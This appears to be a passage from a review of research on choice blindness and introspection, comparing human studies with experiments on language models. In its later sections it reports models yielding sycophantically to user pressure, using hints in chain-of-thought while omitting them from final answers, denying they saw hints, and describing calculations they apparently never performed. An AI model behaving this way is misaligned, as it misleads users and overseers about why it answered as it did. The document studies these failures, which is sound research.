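Guessing would have produced a fully correct description of the shortcuts about 17% of the time. The results for the weights were much better than specialists expected. Morris and colleagues described the home studies to 147 decision scientists, who predicted an average correlation of .44. Only three predicted one as high as .80. The experts were about right on the shortcuts, predicting that 36% of people would describe them correctly.

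Nisbett and Wilson tested introspection by comparing participants with observers, and the participants in their job-application study failed that test. In the study of homes, the observers saw all 100 choices and still did worse than the people who made them. So those people were not relying only on shared theories about what makes a home attractive, or on what anyone could have learned by watching them.

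People may still have had private knowledge that did not come from introspection. A man who has always hated small flats could report that size mattered without remembering any of his 100 choices. Morris and colleagues looked for signs of such knowledge. People with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers did no better when they resembled the person they were judging in traits such as age and background. These checks make this explanation less likely but do not rule it out.

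Carruthers can also accept the result. The people who made the choices could have remembered saying to themselves "too much traffic" as they looked at a table, and on his theory inner speech is evidence that only they have. The study therefore counts against the claim that people are usually ignorant of what drives their choices, but it does not show whether they introspect or interpret evidence about themselves. It also does not refute Chater, because people could have improvised their weights during the first few choices and remembered them afterwards.

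It also gives Scaife some support. Accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and people who scored higher on questionnaires about self-reflection and insight were not reliably more accurate. People who feel they understand their own choices may therefore be no better at explaining them than people who don't.

The conditions also made self-knowledge easier than it is when people choose between two faces. The tables listed every attribute, so people had words for what might have influenced them, and they had been told to pay attention to how they were choosing. They also reported what mattered across 100 choices, which is easier than explaining one. A woman may know that she generally cares about size and still be wrong about why she picked a particular home.

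The study also could not detect the kind of influence that Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers denied. The researchers shuffled the order of the homes and attributes so that position would not distort the weights, and they did not ask anyone to report whether position had affected them. Morris and colleagues propose an experiment that would come closer, in which researchers would use subtle visual cues, which can change how much weight people give to an attribute, and then ask people how their weighting had changed. People are unlikely to have a ready-made theory about such an influence, so an accurate report would be hard to explain without introspection.

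## Language models told that they chose something else

Language models also make choices and give reasons for them, and several researchers have tested how models respond when someone misstates their choice. The results are hard to compare with those from human studies, because a model has different evidence about its earlier choice than a person holding the wrong photograph does.

### What a model can check

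A chat model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It produces each token by processing its context, which includes the user's messages and its own earlier replies. The conversation does not change the model's parameters, the numbers it acquired in training. As Shkolnikov (2026) points out in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, the text so far therefore determines a standard model's internal state. If two conversations contain exactly the same text, the model ends both in the same state.

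The participants in Lund could check the card only against their memory, because they could no longer see the photograph they had chosen. When a user tells a model that it preferred reply A, the model can usually reread the conversation and see that it picked reply B, so it needs very little self-knowledge to object.

Researchers can make the test harder by changing what the context contains:

| What the context contains | What the model has to do to object |
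|---|---|
| Its choice and its reasons, then a false statement about the choice | Read its earlier reply |
| Only the letter of its choice, then a false statement | Read that letter |
| An altered reply in which it seems to have chosen the other option | Judge that it would not have written this |

Altering a model's reply is most like the Swedish election survey, in which the experimenter changed the voters' answer sheets. The voters could still remember filling in the sheet, but a model has no separate memory of writing the original reply. It can detect the change only if the altered reply is unlike its usual writing or conflicts with what it would choose.

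### A false statement about a visible choice

Wu's human participants objected to only 9% of swaps. Developers sometimes use models instead of people to judge which of two AI-written replies is better, so Wu gave a similar test to fifteen models from eight companies to see whether using models would avoid the problem. Each model judged 200 pairs of replies, naming the better one and explaining why. Wu's next message calmly said that the model had preferred the other reply and asked what made that reply stronger. A control condition used the same wording but named the reply the model had really chosen.

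Nine of the models accepted the false statement in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six in 4.1% to 33%. As Wu says, the low rates are not evidence of self-monitoring, because a model can object just by finding a contradiction in the conversation.

The failures are more surprising, because the models could read the correct answer. In a pilot test, DeepSeek-V3 objected in 99 of 100 trials. In one case where it did not object, it had picked the second reply and called the first unhelpful and repetitive. After being told it had picked the first, it described that reply as focused and clear and the second as going off on a tangent.

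The reversal resembles the explanation about the earrings, but it does not show that the model missed the contradiction. The user had asked for an argument in favour of the first reply, and a model trained to be helpful may supply one without disputing the premise. Wu recorded only whether the model objected. Asking the model which letter it had originally given would help show whether it had lost track of its choice or was going along with the user.

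Wu also reports that models accepted the false statement more often when their original preference was weak. However, Wu counted a preference as strong if it agreed with the human label for that pair and weak if it disagreed, and a model can confidently disagree with a human label. Models may instead have given up mistaken choices more readily because a second look at the replies revealed the mistake. The probability a model gave to each letter would have better measured how strongly it preferred one reply.

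### When only a letter remains

In another version, Wu had the models first answer with only a label. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out a chain of thought before answering, accepted 51.7% of the false statements in this version, up from 1.5% when its reasons were in the context. The effect varied widely across the fifteen models. Four accepted reliably more false statements without their reasons, one accepted fewer, and six almost always objected in both versions. Wu's abstract nevertheless describes a general surge from near zero to over 50%.

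Wu concludes that some models only compare the user's statement with the text of their earlier answer, while others go back to the two replies they had judged. The first claim is hard to reconcile with the design, because the letter was still in the context and contradicted the user as plainly as a paragraph of reasons would have. DeepSeek-R1 could have objected every time just by comparing the user's statement with that letter.

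The missing reasons may have mattered because reasons commit a model to a position. Praise for reply A reads much more oddly after a paragraph criticising it than after the letter B alone. DeepSeek-R1 may also have had reasons that it could no longer read, because Wu removed its chain of thought from its answers. To find out which models judge the replies again, a researcher could delete the letter as well. A model that still objected could not be relying on a record of its choice.

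All the models in Wu's preprint date from before 2026. Wu reports that they range from 24 to 235 billion parameters, so they are not small, but the ones from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were lighter versions sold alongside those companies' strongest models. A language model was used to classify which answers were objections, although a second model's classifications matched in 95.8% of cases.

### Calm statements and open pressure

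Wu's models switched far more often when the user openly disagreed with them. In this condition, the user correctly named the model's choice, then said that the other reply was much better and that the model should reconsider. The median model switched in 91.4% of trials. This figure covers thirteen models and excludes two others, because a coding error had mixed the false statement with the pressure in their trials.

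These models had not lost track of their choices, because the user had just restated them. Wu attributes the switches to compliance. Some switches may have been reasonable, because many of the pairs were close and another reader's opinion is a reason to look again. Wu did not include a message that asked the models to reconsider without giving an opinion, so it is unclear how much the opinion contributed.

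*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) compares how much disagreement changes a model's confidence with how much it should. In the main tests, Google's Gemma 3 12B chose which of two latitudes belonged to a city. The researchers then showed it a made-up answer, which they attributed to another model, and told it how often that model was right. They measured Gemma's confidence by the probability it assigned to each answer.

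Bayes' theorem gives the ideal response. Suppose Gemma is 80% confident in answer b, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time says a. Then

P(b is correct) = (0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.63

Gemma's confidence should therefore fall by 17 percentage points. When Gemma could not see its original answer, opposing advice moved its confidence about 2.6 times as far as it should have, on average. In this example, that would leave it 37% confident in b. Supporting advice moved its confidence about 1.1 times as far as it should have. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback may make models too deferential. But since Gemma did not overreact to supporting advice, they doubt that a general tendency to please explains the whole pattern.

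### An answer shown as the model's own

Kumaran and colleagues either left Gemma's original answer in the context or replaced it with "xx". Across all kinds of advice, Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of trials when the original was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. When the original was visible and there was no advice, Gemma never changed its answer. Showing the original answer also raised Gemma's confidence by about 21 percentage points, although it added no new information about the city.

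When the researchers told Gemma that the visible answer came from a different model of similar size, seeing the answer no longer made a reliable difference. Gemma changed the answer in 33.2% of trials when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. Seeing an answer made Gemma more likely to keep it only when the context presented the answer as Gemma's own.

Believing that a choice was their own also mattered to people in the blind-choice experiments. It would be more sensible for a model to give extra weight to another model's answer, which is at least a second opinion, than to its own earlier answer, which contains nothing it could not work out again. Kumaran and colleagues attribute the opposite tendency to a drive for self-consistency. A simpler possibility is that models learn from text in which speakers usually stand by what they have just said, and continue conversations in the same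 way. The experiment shows that ownership matters but does not distinguish between these explanations.

The ownership effect suggests that a false record could influence a model more than a false remark. Kumaran and colleagues tested one such record in a task where Gemma had to say which of two numbers was even. Gemma could do this perfectly, so the researchers could replace its answer with one they knew was wrong. Gemma changed the planted wrong answer in 74.5% of trials and its real answer in 8.8%, so it was not just copying whatever the context attributed to it.

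Even so, Gemma kept the wrong answer about a quarter of the time in a task that was otherwise trivial for it. Advice from the supposed other model may explain some of these cases, because the figure averages over trials with supporting, opposing and no advice. The researchers also never asked Gemma whether it had given the planted answer, and a model can correct a mistake in its earlier reply without detecting that somebody else put it there.

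### Altered replies and a newer model

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, did ask. They tested newer models than Wu's, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, with everyday questions such as whether it preferred indie or blockbuster games. They worded each question seven ways and kept only the questions that the model answered the same way every time. This makes it much less likely that a model accepted an altered choice because it had no real preference.

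The researchers then inserted text arguing for the option the model had consistently rejected into the model's side of the conversation. They altered its reasoning, the opening of its reply, or a whole earlier reply. The altered earlier reply most closely matches a swapped photograph. After that reply, the user asked the model for one final answer.

The researchers recorded whether the model returned to its usual preference. They also asked it to say, without reasoning first, whether any of its earlier text had come from someone else. Claude Opus 4.5 identified the altered text in 9% to 35% of cases, depending on what the researchers had altered, and never attributed its own text to someone else.

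Identifying the text and resisting it often came apart:

| Claude Opus 4.5 | Altered reasoning | Altered opening | Altered earlier reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disowned the text but followed it | 11% | 28% | 4% |
| Claimed the text as its own but returned to its usual preference | 25% | 12% | 28% |

The published figures imply that the 9% is for the trials in which the model's earlier reply was altered. They also imply that the model returned to its usual preference in about a third of those trials and went along with the planted choice in the rest, even though its preference was stable.

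The detection rates depended heavily on how the question was asked, as they do with people. The model detected far more of the alterations when it could reason before answering, or when the researchers described the alterations in more detail. With the most helpful version of the question, it detected 95% of the altered reasoning. The low rates therefore do not show the limit of what the model could recognise.

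When the model claimed the text as its own but returned to its usual preference, it might have ignored the earlier reply and answered the question afresh. It could do this without registering anything wrong, so these cases may not be comparable to those of people who notice a swap and say nothing.

Later tests by Wang and colleagues suggest that models use different cues to detect altered text and to resist it. A mismatch in writing style mainly affected whether a model disowned the text, while a mismatch in preference mainly affected whether it changed course. Across the models, the ability to detect altered text was barely correlated (0.08) with the tendency to resist it.

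### Recognising its own writing

A model may react to unfamiliar text even when it does not report it. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for such a reaction in the model's uncertainty about the next token. They measured this as entropy:

H = −Σ p log p

Here p is the probability of each possible next token, and the sum runs over all of them. If two tokens each have a probability of 50%, H is about 0.69. If one has a probability of 99% and the other 1%, H is about 0.06.

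The researchers gave each of five chat models replies to the same 20 prompts, some written by the model itself and some by the other four. Every model had lower entropy when reading its own replies than any other model's. The effect grew with model size, from almost nothing at about two billion parameters to a clear difference at about 70 billion. A version of Meta's Llama that had not yet been trained as an assistant did not show the effect, so it seems to depend on later training and not just on learning to predict text.

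Like the pupil recordings, this measure may capture a reaction that the model cannot report. G. and Lindsey found that models can also report when someone else has written part of their reply, but traced this ability to a separate mechanism that acts just before the model answers the question. That would help explain why Claude Opus 4.5 could resist altered text while claiming to have written it.

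### Planting an intention

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic altered a model's internal activity as well as its words. Lindsey gave the model a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind. Lindsey then replaced the answer with a random word, such as "bread", and asked the model whether it had meant to say that or had said it by accident. Models usually replied, correctly, that they had not meant to say it.

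A model could reach this answer in two ways. It could reread the sentence and judge that "bread" was an unlikely response, or it could check what it had been about to say. The second is possible even though a model has no separate memory of a deleted reply, because the words before the reply are unchanged and the model's processing of them may include a prediction of what comes next.

Lindsey tested this by inserting the concept of bread into that earlier processing. A model represents text as long lists of numbers, called activations. Lindsey recorded the activations for a request to talk about bread and subtracted the average for requests about other words, which left a pattern specific to bread. He then added this pattern to the activations while the model processed the original sentence.

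With the pattern in place, Claude Opus 4.1 more often said that it had meant the planted word. It also made up reasons why the word had come to mind. In one example, it confidently gave a plausible reason. When the word was "bread", it began a far-fetched explanation and then withdrew it.

Two controls make the result more convincing. Adding a pattern for some other word did not have the same effect, so the change did not come merely from disturbing the model. Adding the right pattern after the planted word, when the user asked whether the model had meant it, did not work either, so the effect depended on the concept being present before the reply.

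This resembles the comparator in theories of human action. The Lund researchers changed only the outcome, but Lindsey also planted a false trace of a matching intention, and the model then accepted the outcome more readily.

Another possible explanation is that the planted pattern changed what the model took the sentence to be about, so that "bread" seemed a natural response when it judged the sentence again. The model could still copy the sentence correctly, which rules out a crude version of this explanation, but it might have understood the same words differently. Lindsey accepts that the model could be using anything from the raw text to a representation of what it intended.

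The ability was also narrow. In a related test, Claude Opus 4.1 had to report a planted concept before mentioning it, and it succeeded in only about 20% of trials. That test worked best when Lindsey added the pattern about two-thirds of the way through the model's layers, whereas the test with the planted word worked best just over halfway. He concludes that models probably have several separate mechanisms instead of one general ability to introspect. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, a follow-up by Macar, Yang, Lindsey and colleagues, found moderate success at detecting planted concepts and no false alarms across a variety of prompts.

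### A secret choice that was never made

All these tests start from a choice or preference the researchers had recorded. Shkolnikov instead examined a case where a model reports a choice it may never have made. He gave Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and respond only with "DONE". After a few more questions, he asked which option they had chosen.

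The models named an option, but their answers were spread across all ten. A person whose answers varied like this might have had a different number in mind each time. Shkolnikov can rule that out for the models because the text up to the last question was identical every time, so the model's state was identical too and could not have represented option 3 on one occasion and option 7 on another. The differences arose only when the model produced its answer, because models usually pick each token partly at random.

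This argument does not rule out a consistent tendency. A model might always lean towards option 7, for example, and that leaning would be part of its state before anyone asked. But the answers were too spread out for any such leaning to have been a settled choice.

In Shkolnikov's tests, the models could keep a secret choice, but only once the context contained one. When he told them that their secret choice was option 8 and later asked for it, they gave that option about 99.9% of the probability. When he had a model produce a choice at random and put that choice into the conversation, the model kept to it about 99% of the time.

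A model that writes private reasoning might therefore make a real secret choice by writing a number in that reasoning before it says "DONE". The choice would last as long as the reasoning stayed in the context. If someone removed the reasoning, as Wu did with DeepSeek-R1, a later report would again be a new answer and not a memory.

The models' explanations followed the same pattern. When asked why they had picked an option, they justified whichever one was now in the conversation. If Shkolnikov had supplied a reason along with the choice, they repeated it. These explanations fit Nick Chater's view that people improvise their reasons when asked. But they are not evidence that people do so, because a person's state, unlike a model's, depends on more than the words spoken so far. Participants in the face experiment had also definitely made a choice, since they had pointed to a photograph.

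### Unreported swaps and training data

Wu argues that choice blindness could damage the training of language models, because much of that training relies on human choices. People compare pairs of replies, and developers use their choices to train a reward model, which gives any reply a score. A language model then learns to write replies that score highly. Reward models usually assume that the difference between two scores determines how likely people are to prefer one reply:

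P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. If A scores one point more, it is about 73%.

To see what wrong choices would do, Wu trained reward models of two sizes, 86 million and two billion parameters, on a public collection of 160,800 pairs of replies after randomly reversing some of the labels. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected replies halved in the smaller model when about 16% of the labels were reversed, and in the larger model when about 33% were. Yet the share of pairs in which the reward model ranked the preferred reply higher, a standard measure of accuracy, fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of the labels reversed and 4.5 points with 30%. Wu concludes that developers could easily overlook the damage.

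A smaller gap is not necessarily damage, however. Suppose 80% of people prefer reply A, and someone reverses a fifth of the labels at random. The share of labels favouring A becomes

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

The score gap that fits these labels under the preference formula falls by nearly half, from about 1.39 to 0.75, but Reply A still scores higher. A reward model trained on noisy labels should be less certain, but it can still rank every pair correctly.

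Wu also used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 replies. The benefit shrank as the share of reversed labels grew. At 50%, the reward model's own scores kept rising, but its picks were no better than random, which was inevitable because labels reversed half the time contain no information about which reply people preferred. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the reward model's ability to tell good replies from bad, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps did much less harm. If people are most likely to accept swaps when a choice is close, errors from choice blindness would be concentrated in the pairs where they do the most damage.

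But Wu's human experiment does not show that choice blindness produces wrong labels. The swapped reply appeared only on the page that asked for reasons, after the website had recorded the right choice. Someone who praised the wrong reply gave a misleading explanation but left the label correct. The label also stayed correct when people noticed the swap and said nothing, although Wu writes that they corrupt the training signal just as much as people who miss it.

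An accepted swap could corrupt a label if a later page showed people the wrong choice to confirm and the website saved that second answer. It could also shift people's tastes and so affect their later judgments, as it did with faces. Wu tested neither possibility, and both require the replies to be swapped, which there is no reason to do in ordinary labelling work. Similarly, when a language model does the judging, its first answer is already recorded, so a false statement about that answer can affect the training data only if the developer uses the second answer.

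## Whether a model's explanation describes how it reached its answer

A language model can correctly report which choice it made and still give a wrong explanation of how it made that choice. Researchers call an explanation faithful to the degree that it matches what produced the answer. A faithful explanation can reveal poor reasoning. For example, if a model picks a wrong answer because the user hinted at it, an explanation that cites the hint as the reason is faithful.

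### Reasons before and after the answer

A model can explain its answer afterwards, or write a chain of thought before answering. Each token depends only on the text before it, so if a model writes "B" and then a paragraph in favour of B, the paragraph cannot have helped to produce the B. Like the explanations in Shkolnikov's tests, it may only justify whichever answer is already in the conversation. The paragraph can still correctly describe how the model reached B, but the model would need some trace of the real causes to draw on.

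A model writes its chain of thought before its answer, so the reasoning can influence the answer, but it may not. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues tested this by altering a model's reasoning and checking whether its answer changed. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) recounts their argument that if the answer stays the same, there is no strong reason to think the reasoning is faithful. By this measure, faithfulness rose with model size up to 13 billion parameters and then fell.

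The title of the 2024 paper suggests that some apparent unfaithfulness may only mean that a model could get the answer right without the reasoning. In the same way, a person who knows that 7 × 8 is 56 can write out the working, and will still say 56 if someone crosses out a line of it. Larger models' explanations are therefore not necessarily less faithful.

### Testing an explanation with a hint

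The most common test of faithfulness changes something that affects the answer, then checks whether the explanation mentions it:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, adding a hint that points to a wrong answer.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the explanation mentions the hint.

Suppose a model answers the same multiple-choice question 100 times and picks the wrong answer, B, five times. When the sentence "A professor thinks the answer is B" is added, it picks B 45 times out of 100 and mentions the professor in its reasoning in nine of those cases. It would probably have picked B anyway in about five of the other 36 cases, so in roughly 31 cases the hint changed the answer and the model's reasoning didn't mention it.

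Nisbett and Wilson had to use the same kind of subtraction to estimate how many students a cue had influenced. With a model, researchers can test whether a hint changed a single answer. They can make the model always pick its most probable token, which makes its answers repeatable. If it then answers C without the hint and B with it, the hint changed that answer. Researchers can't run this test on people, because a shopper asked to judge the same stockings again would remember the first time.

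Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test for chains of thought in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), they found that text suggesting a particular answer significantly shifted the models' answers, but the reasoning did not mention it. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found the same problem in reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* also describes reasoning models that denied seeing any hint in the question and then used it.

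More recent tests examine the chain of thought separately from the answer the user sees. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, gave exam questions with misleading hints to 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download. The models followed the hint in 10,506 cases. In 11.8% of these, neither the chain of thought nor the answer mentioned the hint. In more than half, the answer left out the hint, although the chain of thought usually included it.

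Where models acknowledged the hint depended heavily on the type of hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, they acknowledged it in both the reasoning and the answer in 58.8% of cases. With hints that Young classes as unethical, they mentioned the hint only in the reasoning in 62.7% of cases.

*Lie to Me* (2026) gives separate rates for three models whose answers almost never mentioned the hint:

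| Model | Hint mentioned in the reasoning | Hint mentioned in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |

Anyone reading only the answers would think these models had ignored the hint. The pattern resembles covert detection of a swap, but a model may also omit the hint because its answer is short.

The rates in the table are uncertain. *Lie to Me* calculated them by searching for keywords and treats them as rough. Its score for the overall faithfulness of the reasoning was 69.7% with a language model as judge and 82.6% with a second automated method. That gap of almost 13 percentage points is larger than the share of cases in which Young found no mention of the hint.

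### When leaving out the hint is not a false account

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. One argument for this is that a hint might lead a model to look more closely at option B, and its reasoning might then accurately describe the considerations that decided its answer. That account would be incomplete but not false. The same may be true of the shopper's explanation that the last pair of stockings looked better made.

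To find out whether this happens, researchers need to know where in the reasoning the hint has its effect. *Thought Branches* (2025) suggests cutting the reasoning off at different points and having the model finish it many times from each. If the share of B answers jumps after one sentence, the hint probably had its effect there. If the share rises gradually throughout, the hint has biased the reasoning slightly at every step, and a reader who checked each sentence might find nothing plainly wrong.

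*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) examines influences that come from the reasoning itself. Its researchers edited a model's reasoning to include an instruction to leave an obvious item out of the answer and a motive for doing so. In one version, the motive for leaving out Einstein is that pseudo-scientific groups have co-opted his name. In an extreme version, the motive is hatred of humans. As the title states, the inserted reasoning shaped the answers, but the models would not say so.

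A chain of thought can therefore help cause an answer and still be missing from the explanation that follows. The model did not write the inserted motive, though, and if it treated the text as someone else's, as Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes did with altered replies, it might have had some reason not to call the motive its own, but its explanation would still have left out what changed its answer.

### Mental arithmetic

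A hint test reveals one cause of an answer but not the rest of the process. Anthropic has developed methods for tracing parts of that process inside a model. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues applied them to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), and Anthropic summarised the findings in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025). One task was to add 36 and 59 without writing out the steps.

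The model ran two computations in parallel. One estimated the sum, and the other worked out its last digit. If the estimate puts the total in the nineties, and 6 + 9 ends in 5, the answer must be 95. But when asked how it got 95, the model described the method taught in school, of carrying the 1.

Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic "in its head" without such guidance. Nisbett and Wilson proposed something similar about people. The question put to the model was also ambiguous, like "Why did you choose her?", because it could be read as a request for either a justification or an account of the process. Carrying the 1 justifies 95 even if the model didn't get there that way.

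Other models also seem to add in ways that schools don't teach. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix. They propose that the models add by manipulating these helices, using what they call the "Clock" algorithm.

Anthropic's tracing also found explanations that matched the computation. When Claude had to find the square root of 0.64, its reasoning included the square root of 64, and the researchers found that intermediate step inside the model. But when it had to find the cosine of a large number, it claimed to have done a calculation, and the researchers found no trace of it. When given a hint about the answer, Claude sometimes worked backwards and made up steps that would lead to that answer.

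The missing calculation is weaker evidence than the other two cases. Anthropic says its method captures only a fraction of what a model computes, even for short prompts, so the model could have done a calculation that the method missed. The method can also introduce artefacts that do not reflect how the model actually works.

### Supplying the fact that was missing

Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, starts from the model's own explanation. When the stated reason for rejecting a candidate is a missing fact, a researcher can supply the fact and see whether the decision changes.

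In one example, a model had to identify which of two films had the director who died later. It was given short profiles of six candidates and chose *Nootrukku Nooru*. Its explanation was that it had ruled out *The Hole in the Wall* because the profile did not mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence to that profile stating that the director died in 2010, the model switched to *The Hole in the Wall*. It kept its original choice when the added sentence was about a season of Chilean football instead. The sentence about the director was false, but this did not matter for the test, because the model's stated reason was only that the profile lacked the information.

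Rastogi ran 1,264 such items on six open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Each item also included a test that added the same two sentences to the profile of a candidate the model had not mentioned. If the missing fact really mattered to the model's choice, the model might be expected to respond to it there too.

The table gives odds ratios. In the first set, only the missing fact drew the model to the rejected candidate in 25 items, and only the irrelevant sentence did in 7, so the odds ratio is 25 / 7, or 3.57. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. An asterisk marks results that are still statistically reliable after correcting for 12 comparisons.

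| Comparison | First models, four options | Other models, four options | First models, six options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing fact against irrelevant sentence, rejected candidate | 3.57* | 1.67 | 2.13 |
| Missing fact against irrelevant sentence, unmentioned candidate | 2.83 | 3.25 | 4.40* |
| Missing fact, rejected against unmentioned candidate | 1.89 | 0.83 | 2.04* |
| Irrelevant sentence, rejected against unmentioned candidate | 2.11 | 1.22 | 4.00* |

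The ratio of 3.57 is the best evidence that a stated reason matters, and it stayed reliable when Rastogi left out any one of the three models. But its 95% interval runs from 1.54 to 8.26, and the effect was small in absolute terms. The two sentences gave different results in only 32 of about 380 items. The missing fact came out ahead in 25 of those and behind in 7, a net difference of roughly 5% of all items.

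Rastogi designed the experiment mainly to detect an effect at the unmentioned candidate with four options. That result (2.83) was not significant after the correction. The corresponding result with six options was still significant, but it depended on a single model.

The most reliable result in the table concerns an irrelevant sentence, not missing facts. With six options, the same irrelevant sentence led models to switch to the rejected candidate more often than to the unmentioned one (p = 0.0008). The rejected candidate tends to be the runner-up, so any change to its profile may be enough to make models choose it. A switch after an edit therefore doesn't by itself show that the model responded to the edit's content.

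The edited text causes further problems, because the two added sentences differed in more than the missing fact:

- **Other candidates.** The relevant sentence mentioned another candidate more often (28% against 4%). This probably did not create the effect, which grew when Rastogi kept only items where neither sentence did so.
- **Fluency.** The sentences also differed in how natural they read. Among the third of items where they were most alike in this respect, the odds ratio fell from 3.57 to 2.00 and was no longer reliable. For this reason, Rastogi says that the comparisons put bounds on an effect without establishing one.
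- **The right answer.** An added date can change which candidate the question favours, which would make a switch reasonable. In the first set, however, the effect was larger for items where this could not happen.

Even if the edit were perfect, the model would answer again without access to its earlier rejection, so its second answer would be a new decision. Rastogi compares this with choice blindness and concludes that nobody yet knows whether the stated reason caused the original decision.

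In about 32% of the rejections that named a specific missing fact, the profile contained that fact. Rastogi did not use these items for the edits. Their stated reasons misdescribed the text, much like the remark about the earrings, but they could still be true about the decision, since a model that overlooked a date could have rejected the film for lacking one.

### Predicting and describing oneself

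*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) compared models' knowledge of themselves with an observer's, as Nisbett and Wilson had done with people. The researchers asked a model to predict a property of its reply to a hypothetical prompt, such as whether the reply would be an even number or what its second letter would be. The model had to answer without a chain of thought. The researchers then gave it the actual prompt and checked the prediction against its reply.

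Models predicted their own behaviour poorly at first, so the researchers trained them on examples of it, which raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 32.6% to 49.4%. They then trained a second model to predict the first one's behaviour, but the first model still predicted itself better. Llama 70B, for instance, was 17 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4o at predicting Llama's behaviour, although GPT-4o was the more capable model. Models did not have this advantage on complex tasks such as writing a story.

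Predicting an answer is different from knowing what caused it. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model asked to predict the second letter of its answer might work out the answer internally and then read off the letter. A person could likewise give the second letter of their favourite ice cream flavour without knowing why they like it.

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) tested knowledge of causes more directly. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on the choices of 100 imaginary customers, such as Macbeth buying a flat. Random weights set how much each of five attributes mattered to a customer, so Macbeth might strongly prefer low ceilings. The training data included the choices but not the weights.

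The researchers used each model's later choices to estimate the weights it had learned, then asked it in separate conversations how much each attribute mattered. The models could not reread their choices, and they could not guess Macbeth's weights from common sense because the weights were random. In a second stage, the researchers trained the models to report weights accurately for some customers and tested them on others. The table shows the correlation between the weights the models reported and those they used.

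| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Reports from the original models, which had not learned the random weights | .10 | −.01 |
| Reports after learning the random weights | .54 | .50 |
| The same, after training on accurate reports | .74 | .75 |
| Reports on preferences the models already had, before that training | .46 | .40 |
| The same, after that training | .71 | .70 |

Plunkett and colleagues note that the trained models come close to the .80 that Morris and colleagues found for people choosing homes. The comparison is loose because the people had no training in reporting their weights and each answered only for themselves, while the models answered for 100 customers.

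The last two rows of the table are harder to interpret. The models' existing preferences probably reflected common sense about what a customer would want, so another model might have guessed the weights just as well. Testing this would require an observer, as in the studies by Binder and Morris.

The results also do not show how the models knew the random weights. Learning to choose low ceilings for Macbeth may also have taught them to say that Macbeth likes low ceilings, in which case they could answer without introspecting. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and take no position on whether the models introspect.

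Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, found no sign of introspection in 21 open models that had received no special training for the task. They used pairs of sentences that differed slightly, one grammatical and one not. A model's own preference between two sentences is easy to measure:

preference = log P(first sentence) − log P(second sentence)

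The researchers measured the probability that each model would write each sentence, and also asked the model which sentence was better English. If models introspect, a model's answers should match its own probabilities better than they match another model's.

The choice of observer matters because two models with similar training will have similar probabilities, so an answer that fits one will fit the other. Song and colleagues therefore included nearly identical models, such as versions of one model that differed only in their random starting values. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than the similarity between the two models would predict. The same was true when models had to predict the next word.

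This weakens the earlier result of Binder and colleagues, who did not control for similarity in this way. Llama may have predicted its own behavior better than GPT-4o could because the two models work differently, without Llama introspecting. But the grammar study's researchers concede that other settings, such as larger commercial models, might give a different result. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) describes the models that failed as smaller ones, although one had 405 billion parameters. Models may also be able to report other things even if they cannot report their probabilities for sentences, as people can report a headache but not their blood pressure.

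### What should count as introspection

Part of the disagreement is about how to define introspection. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) propose an undemanding definition, under which a model's report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state that helped cause the report.

Comșa and Shanahan discuss two cases. In the first, Google's Gemini wrote a poem about elephants and said that its creative process included reading the poem aloud several times. It could not have done this, and they conclude that it was imitating the way people describe writing. In the second, Gemini wrote a sentence about elephants and had to judge whether its temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words, was high or low. The temperature was high, which made the sentence strange, and Gemini correctly inferred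 the setting from the strangeness. They count this as a minimal case of introspection because the setting caused the report by way of the sentence.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object with an example. An experimenter takes a sleeping woman's temperature and shows her the thermometer when she wakes. She correctly says that she has a fever, and the fever caused her report, but she has only read a thermometer. They therefore require introspection to involve privileged access, meaning that the process behind a self-report must be more reliable than any process an outsider could use with the same or less computation.

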